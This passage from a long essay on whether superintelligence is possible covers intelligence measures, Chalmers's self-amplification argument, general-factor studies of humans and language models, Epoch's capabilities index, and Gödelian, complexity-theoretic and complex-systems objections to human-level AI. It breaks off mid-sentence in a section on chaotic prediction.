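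Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses out on rewards. But the score doesn't depend on how an agent got its initial knowledge. A gigantic table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. For Chollet, a system that has been given all the answers shows no intelligence by producing them. Legg and Hutter also give no credit for using less computing power. They argue that a rat as good as a human at learning and solving problems would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

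A machine could be superintelligent by one definition but not the other. If it had read millions of times more than any person could, it might outperform every scientist while learning much less from each page. Chalmers would count this machine as superintelligent because he measures intelligence by what a system can do. Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. This is more relevant to the amplification argument, because each new designer has to solve problems that no earlier designer solved, and there may be little existing experience to learn from.

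Goldfeder and colleagues prefer measures of learning because testing what a system can do requires an endlessly growing list of tasks, while researchers can test learning by timing how fast the system picks up new ones. They would still have to choose which new tasks to use. One system might learn languages faster and another might learn games faster, so researchers would again have to decide how much weight to give each ability.

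### Better at everything

The weights don't matter when one mind is superior to another in every dimension of intelligence. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the technology policy centre's blog, gives the example of a centre fielder in baseball. The position requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every centre fielder in the major leagues is better at it than the blog's author because each is far better at every one of those skills. A machine could be more intelligent than a person in the same way.

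This relation is called *dominance*. Consider three systems with scores out of 100 for three abilities:

| System | Mathematics | Planning | Persuasion | Average with equal weights | Average with 90% of the weight on planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 80.75 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 51.5 |
| C | 40 | 95 | 30 | 55 | 89 |

System A scores at least 15 points higher than B in every ability, so it dominates B and leads by at least 15 points in any weighted average. The order of A and C depends on the weights, because A wins with equal weights and C wins if planning counts for enough. Kelly is right about pairs like A and C but not about pairs like A and B. Dominance requires only an order within each ability, not numerical scores.

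*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly defines one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more.

One agent can dominate another only on a restricted list of abilities. Leike and Hutter prove that if agents are compared across every environment a computer could simulate, none ever dominates another. For any agent, however foolish, we can invent an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival for doing anything else. So we have to choose which abilities matter, though we don't have to agree on how much each one matters.

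A reader of the Princeton post objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but are much less sure what intelligence consists of. The objection is fair, but a longer list of tasks would solve most of the problem. If a machine beat every human at every intellectual task anyone could think of, it would be odd not to call it superintelligent because someone might later think of another.

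Dominance is also a very strict test. Humans do not dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns, and a machine that surpassed us in everything except recognising faces would not dominate us. Dominance is enough to make one system more intelligent than another, but these cases show that it isn't necessary. It also doesn't show how large the difference is. A machine that was slightly better than the best human at everything would be greater-than-human AI, but not superintelligence.

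### An explosion without intelligence

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers avoids a single scale by removing intelligence from the argument and using two specific capacities instead, which he calls G and H. G amplifies itself, because systems with more of it are better at creating systems with still more. H is some other capacity that we care about. He suggests that G might be programming ability and H some form of reasoning.

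The argument requires two relations between capacities, both of which assume that we can measure each capacity with a positive number:

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever one system has more G than another, the ratio between their levels of H is at least as large as the ratio between their levels of G. A system with twice as much G has at least twice as much H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H we choose, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds it.

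Loose tracking is a much weaker condition. Suppose H goes up by one each time G is multiplied by ten. When G rises from 100 to 1,000, H rises only from 2 to 3, so G does not strictly track H. But a large enough G will still produce as much H as we like.

Chalmers also defines G′ ("G prime") as the highest level of G that a system is able to create in another system. G is *self-amplifying* for humans if we can create systems with more G than we have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in those systems and their successors. The proof then goes as follows:

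1. Call humans AI₀. We can create a system, AI₁, that has more G than we do. Let δ be the ratio of its G to ours, which is greater than 1.
2. Because G strictly tracks G′, the G′ of AI₁ is at least δ times our own G′.
3. Our own G′ is at least as high as the G of AI₁, since we were able to create AI₁. The G′ of AI₁ is therefore at least δ times its own G, so it can create an AI₂ with at least δ times as much G as it has.
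4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later system. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level, so absent defeaters it will eventually pass any level we choose.
5. If G loosely tracks H, then H will also pass any level we choose.

If δ is 1.5, for instance, G will be more than a hundred times the human level after 12 generations. If the level of H that we care about requires a thousandfold rise in G, reaching it will take 18 generations.

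Kelly and LeCun could accept every definition in this argument, because programming is one dimension of ability and a specialised skill. Nobody has to compare it with a squirrel's memory or decide whether human intelligence is general. But the claim that G strictly tracks G′ is the proportionality thesis applied to a single capacity, so this version answers the objection that intelligence can't be measured but not the objection that returns might diminish.

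It also adds a new way for the argument to fail, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Programming ability might explode without much improving science, diplomacy or anything else. Chalmers replies that G doesn't have to track H directly, as long as it tracks the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant programmer might be no happier than anyone else, but might be better at designing happy systems. As with the proportionality thesis, the relation has to hold for only one type of system.

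When Chalmers presented an early version of this argument in a 2009 talk, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had not specified G, the capacities linked to it, or the mathematical function linking them. The published paper dealt with part of this by defining the two kinds of tracking and giving programming as a candidate for G. It did not show that programming ability, or any other real capacity, satisfies the definitions. Chalmers called the strength of these correlations "a substantive open question" and warned that abilities that go together in humans might not do so in machines.

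## Evidence from tests on whether abilities rise together

The strength of Chalmers's correlation obstacle depends on how closely different mental abilities are correlated. Psychologists have measured this in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently applied the same methods to AI models.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests have little in common. He suggested that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, lay behind them all. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews later research that found the same pattern in many populations and cultures. Sets of tests that psychologists designed independently also rank people almost identically by g, with a correlation above 0.95. (A correlation of 1 means that two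 sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.)

Psychologists extract g with factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many test scores. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people.

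Suppose people take three tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Scaling each test to a variance of 1 makes the total variance 3. Because every pair correlates equally, the first component weights the tests equally, and its variance is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, or 67 per cent of the total. The other two components account for 17 per cent each.

Such percentages can overstate how closely abilities rise together, especially when there are few tests. Three uncorrelated tests would still give a first component that accounts for 33 per cent of the variance. In general, if k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is r + (1 − r)/k, so thirty tests correlating at 0.5 would give only 52 per cent. In tests of people, the share is usually between 40 and 60 per cent.

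The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Chalmers cites, argued in 2007 that g is a statistical artefact. When all the tests correlate positively, the first component must give positive weight to every test, so finding such a component adds nothing to the positive correlations Spearman had already noticed. Test designers also expect abilities to correlate, and tend to drop tests that don't fit. Shalizi is right that the calculation can't reveal a cause, but the positive correlations are real and could arise in several ways.

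### Three ways to get the same correlations

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have identified it with processing speed or with a particular network in the brain. On any of these views, scores on different tests correlate because they all depend on one thing.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between tests don't require a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements, or "bonds", each stronger in some people than in others. If every test draws on 50 of them and any two tests share 25, the scores correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. The first component of three such tests then accounts for 67 per cent of the variance, even though the model contains no general ability.

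In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism. Under mutualism, abilities start out independent but help one another grow. For example, a good vocabulary makes it easier to follow a maths lesson. Suppose each of three abilities has a limit it would reach without help from the others, and the three limits are unrelated. With that help, each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the final level of each of the other two. If people vary equally in all three limits, the final levels again correlate at 0.5.

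We can't tell from test scores alone which explanation is right, since all three can produce the same scores. The explanations differ in what they imply would happen if someone altered a mind instead of testing it. With bodies, for example, people with long arms tend to have long legs, but surgically lengthening someone's legs does not lengthen their arms.

If Spearman was right, and machines can have whatever g is, a designer could raise one quantity and improve everything. A mind with far more of it than any human would be far ahead across the board. (If g is only processing speed, Chalmers would not count more of it as more intelligence.)

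Suppose that, in Thomson's version, a designer strengthens all 50 bonds behind programming by one unit each. The programming score rises by 50, and the score for any ability that shares half of those bonds rises by 25. If a machine's programming shared no bonds with its other abilities, strengthening those bonds would improve only its programming.

The gains are smaller in the mutualism example. If each natural limit is 60, all three abilities settle at 100. Increasing one limit to 78 raises that ability to 120 and the others only to 105. Even these gains depend on the abilities developing together, which might not happen in a machine that engineers assembled from finished parts. If g is merely a summary of human scores, as Shalizi holds, it gives no reason to expect any particular profile in a mind far above the human range.

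Krakauer also cites evidence of a general factor in mice. That factor ranks mice against other mice, but it can't measure how far humans are above them. Similarly, a general factor among AI models can show that their abilities rise together, but not how the models compare with people.

### One factor or several in AI models

To apply these methods to AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. Once there were enough capable models to compare, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these factors were far from independent, since comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling.

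Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They found one factor that contributed strongly to every benchmark and a smaller one for literacy and specialist knowledge. They described their main result as achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled accumulated knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The amplification argument depends more on the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

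Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a few components of this kind rise predictably with the computing power used in training, within each model family. Later analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
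|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM collection | Exploratory factor analysis | Three correlated factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor with 66% of the variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components | First component with about half |
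| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Krakauer's is the highest partly because it comes from only five benchmarks. Epoch estimated many missing scores from similar cases, which may have made its results look more uniform than they are. Still, every study except the earliest found one dominant factor.

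*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because the result suggests that many of them measure the same thing. If so, a model's general factor depends partly on which tests people have chosen to give it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the common factor to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated from 41 benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on more than one, and fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's capability to its expected score. On a typical curve, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty might score 50 per cent. Another 20 points on the index would raise its score to 88 per cent, and 20 more to 98 per cent. The two gains represent equal progress on the index, but the first adds 38 percentage points to the benchmark score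 and the second only 10.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum score. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169. On 17 November, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2's score is 16 per cent higher than GPT-5's, but ratios of scores on the index are meaningless, so this doesn't show that it is 16 per cent more capable. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models could complete. If that relationship still held, the 24-point gap between the two models would mean tasks about 28 times as long. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to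 IQ, where the size of the intervals also comes from the statistician's assumptions. The index therefore doesn't supply the ratios that Chalmers's proportionality thesis needs.

A rising index also can't prove that abilities must rise together, because Epoch assumes a single dimension of capability when it calculates the scores. When Epoch checks how well that assumption fits, it finds that one number predicts most benchmark results well. But a model that is excellent in one narrow field may get a low score.

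### Shared causes

Epoch describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

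Differences in release date alone can make unrelated skills appear to share a common factor. Suppose developers improve each of two unrelated skills by 10 points a year, and individual models scatter independently around each trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. The two skills will correlate at about 0.92 among models released evenly over six years, but at only 0.25 among models released within a single year.

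Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' ranks on different benchmarks. It warns that some benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in roughly the same order. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated at 0.68, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. This small gap is more telling than the overall median, because release dates can raise both figures but don't explain why they are so close.

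Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting from each model's score the score that its release date would predict. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. So progress over time doesn't fully explain the common factor. But two models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training budget, and the more expensive one will usually do better at everything.

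Scores also rise together because developers train their models on overlapping text from the internet and aim to do well on benchmarks they already know about. The samples consist almost entirely of models built to do many things. If the samples included programs like AlphaGo, which can't attempt most of the tests, the common factor would look much weaker.

Krakauer thinks the factor is already weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the next six months, and 64 per cent among later ones. The last group contained only four models, too few for Krakauer to confirm the change statistically. Krakauer also found that once the general factor is removed, the remaining correlations between five benchmarks are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because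 when five tests count about equally towards the factor, what remains of each score is roughly its distance from the model's own average. These distances must add up to zero, which forces their correlations to average about −0.25.

Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. After Krakauer allowed for release dates, the weakest correlation was 0.47, between school arithmetic and PhD-level science. This suggests at least two partly separate groups of abilities within the general factor.

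Epoch's second component is a more direct test, because it seems to reflect a developer's choice. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out long computer tasks on their own, but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The post's author counted this as a little evidence for the contingent world, though the component was only borderline significant. Anthropic's models were still competent at mathematics, and improving one ability may well have helped the others, but by much less.

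In the contingent world, where models have no deep common ability, all their abilities can still rise, but developers have to pay for each improvement. The author doubted that the number of tasks developers could train a model on had any limit in principle. If that is right, the lack of a common ability would make superintelligence more expensive but not impossible. But training task by task is harder to extend to tasks that no human can do, because there are no human examples to train on.

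### Abilities that lag behind

Test scores can show a strong common factor even when models have large gaps in their abilities. Factor analysis works on differences between models, so it cannot detect a gap when every model scores zero on the ability. To find such gaps, researchers have to start from a list of abilities instead of from existing benchmarks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests. The theory puts the general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow abilities below those. The paper weights ten broad abilities equally, and a system scores 100 per cent if it matches a well-educated adult in all of them.

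| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, yet three of the ten abilities did not improve. The most serious gap is in storing long-term memories, which includes learning new facts and procedures from recent experience and keeping them. GPT-5 scored zero on this, despite full marks in mathematics. Like the simulated fly, it could act on what it already had but could not store anything new.

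GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so this profile no longer describes what the best AI can do. It is still good evidence about how abilities rise, because it compares two models from the same company. The scoring also hides unevenness above the level of an educated adult, because it gives no extra credit for exceeding that level. A system that surpassed every mathematician would still get 10 out of 10.

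Some gaps involve tasks that almost anyone can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) collected 544 easy questions in groups of four closely related versions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They published the results in November 2026, the same month that AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

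The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The five averaged 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right on every repeated attempt at every version in a group. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with an independent 3 per cent chance of error on each question would get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. But the drop was far larger for weaker models. One of them solved nearly every group of questions at least some of the time, but solved fewer than a fifth of the groups consistently.

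Across all the models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This is better evidence about the correlation obstacle than a correlation across models, because the researchers varied how long the models reasoned and compared the effect on different abilities.

These questions can't show how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to people. For questions selected this way, 96 to 98 per cent is a high score, which suggests that the remaining failures are mostly lapses in things the best models can usually do.

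### What the abilities that build AI bring with them

Programming and mathematics are among the abilities that matter most for building AI. In general-purpose models, they have improved along with scientific knowledge, reading and reasoning, so the extreme form of the correlation obstacle, in which nothing else improves, has not appeared. Some abilities have lagged behind, however, which is the partial form of the obstacle. Anthropic's work on coding did not bring equal gains in vision, and the mathematics scores of OpenAI's models rose from 4 to 10 while the models got no better at storing memories.

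Chalmers's argument needs other abilities to track programming only loosely, so they can rise much more slowly. In the mutualism example, the other abilities gain a quarter as much as the one the designer improves. If that continued without limit, they would eventually pass any level. In Thomson's version, they gain only through the bonds they share with programming, and would stop gaining once those bonds could get no stronger. Benchmark results from existing models fit either pattern, so we can't tell from them whether the correlations would continue far above the human range.

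His other reply, that programming ability need only bring the ability to build systems with other abilities, fits the record better. GPT-4 scored zero for both vision and hearing, and two years later GPT-5 scored 4 for vision and 6 for hearing. Developers could add hearing by training models on sound, without relying on mathematical skill to produce it. A machine as good at AI research as those developers could also work on whatever abilities it lacked.

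To do this, it would need a way to tell whether a new system was better than the last. That is fairly easy for mugs in a picture and for code, which either runs or doesn't. It is much harder for wisdom, which Chalmers thought might correlate less well with measured intelligence than the ability to calculate does. He suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make an intelligence explosion interesting. The evidence from AI models supports him for abilities that people or machines can reliably test, but it doesn't settle the question for other abilities.

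## Limits that mathematics and physics set on any intelligence

Mathematics and physics limit how far any of a machine's abilities can rise, however closely those abilities are correlated. Critics of superintelligence have proposed several such limits, from theorems of logic to the energy that computing requires. To rule out superintelligence, a limit must be real and must also lie below the level of superintelligence. The speed of light, for example, is a real limit on trains, but it is far too high to prevent anyone from building a faster one.

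### Gödel's theorems and the human mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that any consistent system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable, and that no such system can prove its own consistency. Every formal system corresponds to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, so the theorems also apply to what a computer could prove.

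In 1961 Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines. For any consistent system F, a logician can construct a true statement, its Gödel sentence G(F), that F cannot prove. Lucas reasoned that we can see G(F) is true, so we can do something F can't, whatever F is. If he was right, no computer could fully match a human mathematician.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that we can see only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, which F can prove too. To know that G(F) is true, we would also have to know that F is consistent. But a system that captured human reasoning might be as complex as a brain, and there is no reason to think we could tell whether something so complex was consistent.

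Penrose tried to fill this gap in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that if our reasoning consists of axioms and rules, we would surely recognise the axioms as true and the rules as valid. We would then know that the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers replied that a simulated brain or a neural network takes in a statement, processes it and answers yes or no, rather than working from axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such system into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the original network and no easier to check.

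Chalmers thought a second argument, near the end of Penrose's third chapter, was much better. Suppose I know that I am the formal system F. I also know that I am sound, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But I am now F′, and F′ can't prove that sentence. This is a contradiction, so I can't know that I am any formal system.

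Chalmers found that one of Penrose's assumptions, that I know for certain that I am sound, leads to a contradiction on its own. The contradiction comes from a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". A reasoner can work out that believing G would make its beliefs inconsistent. If it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. But this conclusion is G itself, so the reasoner now believes G, and its beliefs are inconsistent. This reasoning does not assume that the reasoner is a machine. A human who was certain of being sound would have the same problem, so Penrose's contradiction is no evidence that minds are not machines.

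Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains that Gödel claimed to have established only that either no machine can match the mathematical output of an idealised human mind, or there are mathematical truths that such a mind could never prove, or both. Gödel believed the first but did not think he could prove it. Koellner sets out the assumptions about truth and proof that both sides appear to share, and shows that Gödel's either-or claim follows from them. Results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the stronger claim, that the mind cannot be mechanised, does not follow from those assumptions.

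All these arguments concern what an idealised mind could do in principle. Even if one of them succeeded, it would not show that any real mathematician, with a short life and a limited memory, is better than a computer. AI systems have now proved results about computation that human experts had failed for years to prove.

Gödel's theorems limit machines, but the limit is different for each system. The standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, but the standard axioms of set theory can prove it. Set theory cannot prove its own consistency, though a stronger system could. Humans are not known to be ahead of every possible machine at any point in this sequence.

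### Bringsjord's two levels of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, one of the philosophers in the 2012 symposium, used the theory of computation to argue that a machine at the Turing level can never create a "super-Turing" machine. A super-Turing machine could do things that no Turing machine can, such as determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. He concluded that a series of machines, each designing the next, would never reach superintelligence if it began with ordinary AI. He also held that humans are above the Turing level, which would put even human-level AI out of reach.

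Chalmers gave four replies. The simplest is that intelligence is not the same as computational class. The whole range from mice to Einstein could fit within the Turing level, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of that level.

Chalmers also thought a Turing-level machine might be able to create a super-Turing one. Computability theory covers only what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, an AI could observe them, then send ordinary computable instructions to equipment that builds a device that uses them.

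Chalmers also replies that Bringsjord's article did not argue for its claim that humans are above the Turing level. Bringsjord had relied elsewhere on Gödelian arguments, which Chalmers thinks fail. If humans are above that level, Chalmers gives the same answer he gave to Lucas and Penrose, that engineers could use whatever process in the brain puts them there.

The reply about the range of intelligence within one class is enough to defeat the argument. The replies that depend on super-Turing processes are more speculative, because nobody has found a physical process that computes what a Turing machine can't. But if no such process exists, humans are at the Turing level too, and Bringsjord's barrier is well above both humans and machines.

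### Problems that take too long

A computer may be able to solve a problem in principle but take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if there is an efficient way to check a proposed solution. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method of solving it would give an efficient method for everything in NP. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, an assumption known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

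If that assumption is correct, faster machines help little with the hardest cases. Suppose the best method for solving a puzzle with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, and a computer can solve at most 100 parts in a day. A computer a thousand times faster could solve about 110, and one a million times faster about 120. This is the logarithmic pattern Yudkowsky described. If designing better minds followed the same pattern, the proportionality thesis would be doubtful.

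But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and practical problems may be much easier. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives an example from a 1992 paper by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest. They considered a neural network with only two hidden units and one output, and proved that it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether any setting of the network's values will classify a given set of examples correctly. Yet developers routinely train networks with billions of values. The theorem covers every possible set of examples, and the training data that developers use is evidently not among the hardest. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* also cautions that the existence of good values doesn't guarantee that a training method will find them.

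*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) proves a more general result about learning. If some problems in NP have no efficient solution, even for methods that make random choices, then there is at least one class of patterns, of a very broad type, that no efficient learner can learn from a reasonable number of examples, whatever form the learner's answers take. But the result doesn't show that the patterns in language, physics or engineering belong to such a class.

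If an ordinary computer could simulate the brain efficiently, people can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently either. When they seem to, they are dealing with easy cases or accepting approximate answers. A delivery company, for example, needs a short route for its vans, not the shortest possible one. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to think that human performance is close to the best achievable on the problems people care about, though it suggests that a superintelligence would find some problems as hopeless as we do.

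### The claimed proof that AI cannot learn to be human

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) apply complexity theory to human-level AI. They say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

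In the proof, an engineer called Dr Ingenia wants to build an AI by learning from records of human behaviour. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds appropriately more often than random guessing would by a modest margin. According to the theorem, this is intractable even though she doesn't have to succeed every time.

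The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem could also solve another one already known to be hard. That problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, concerns a set of binary strings, where each string is labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to determine which. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the labelled strings and test the program it produced. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist; otherwise, there probably isn't one. She would then have efficiently solved a problem that experts believe has no efficient solution.

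Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the reduction gives her one that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, including strings scrambled by a cryptographic code. Human behaviour is far more orderly. A record of people playing chess, for instance, contains almost only legal moves. A method could work well on such data and fail completely on scrambled strings, so its existence would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

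Guerzhoy also pointed out that the proof would still work if human behaviour were replaced with the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to test image recognition. It would then show that no computer could learn to classify those photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Computers have been classifying ImageNet photographs since 2012.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language research, describes the theorem more cautiously than the paper's abstract does, reporting from a talk by van Rooij that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real learning systems have assumptions built in. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet were suited to pictures because they scanned every part of the image with the same small detector. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, no such built-in preference, or *inductive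 bias*, can help with every problem, but a system only needs one that suits the problem at hand. Children, too, learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples, presumably because evolution gave them suitable biases.

To prove that human-like AI cannot be learned, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, then show that no suitable bias exists. Showing that one part of human behaviour is hard to learn would not be enough. For example, nobody can predict a message that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but an AI would not need to do so to be as intelligent as a person. Guerzhoy showed only that the impossibility of learning human-like AI remains unproved, not that such AI is learnable.

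Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from our own existence. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is computationally intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened. This is a version of the evolutionary argument, so the same observation selection effect weakens it.

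Even a correct proof of a limit on learning from human examples would not rule out other methods. Emulation copies a brain instead of inferring its behaviour from examples, and a program can become better than people at a task by practising it, without imitating them.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith object to every route at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". In the first edition, Landgrebe and Smith give the argument in outline:

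1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

They mean that human-level AI will never be built, and they say the same of AI as intelligent as a crow. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. They say that getting around their argument would require a mathematical advance more far-reaching than the invention of calculus.

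In a review, the philosopher Simon (2023) lists the seven features that one definition of a complex system requires. For example, the system's parts and boundaries change over time, a supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and it is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later. Weather and stock markets are typical cases.

The third premise is less secure than the well-tested laws of physics that rule out perpetual motion machines. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly write that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model complex systems, which leaves open whether new mathematics could. A textbook on complex systems that they cite rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible.

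Simon weakens the argument further by distinguishing between predicting a particular system and simulating one of the same kind. Meteorologists can't predict exactly when and where a hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. In the same way, a model that couldn't predict what you will say tomorrow might still produce a mind of the same general kind as yours. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody will ever make a perfect copy of a particular person, but human-level AI requires only a system somewhere in the human range. Eon Systems' simulated fly, for example, behaved like a fly without predicting what any actual fly would do next.

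Their first premise is the least plausible. Rapaport thinks AI should aim to reproduce what the brain achieves, not how it does so. He reports that Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and the second edition of their book still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". Language models do not emulate brains, but GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing when Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with educated adults. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that this is not true mastery, but they can't easily explain how a method that was supposed to be incapable of human language got this far.

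They also argue that an intelligent machine would have to cope with complex systems, such as weather and markets, that no model can predict well enough. Simon replies that people don't predict them well either. If coping with a hurricane only takes rough forecasts, a machine can cope too. If it takes accurate long-term prediction, humans can't do it, so human-level intelligence can't require it. Rapaport similarly asks whether self-driving cars need to be mathematically perfect or just safer than human drivers.

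### How far ahead any mind could predict

Landgrebe and Smith are right that chaos puts many predictions out of reach, and this applies to a superintelligence as well. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the initial error is e₀, the error after t days is
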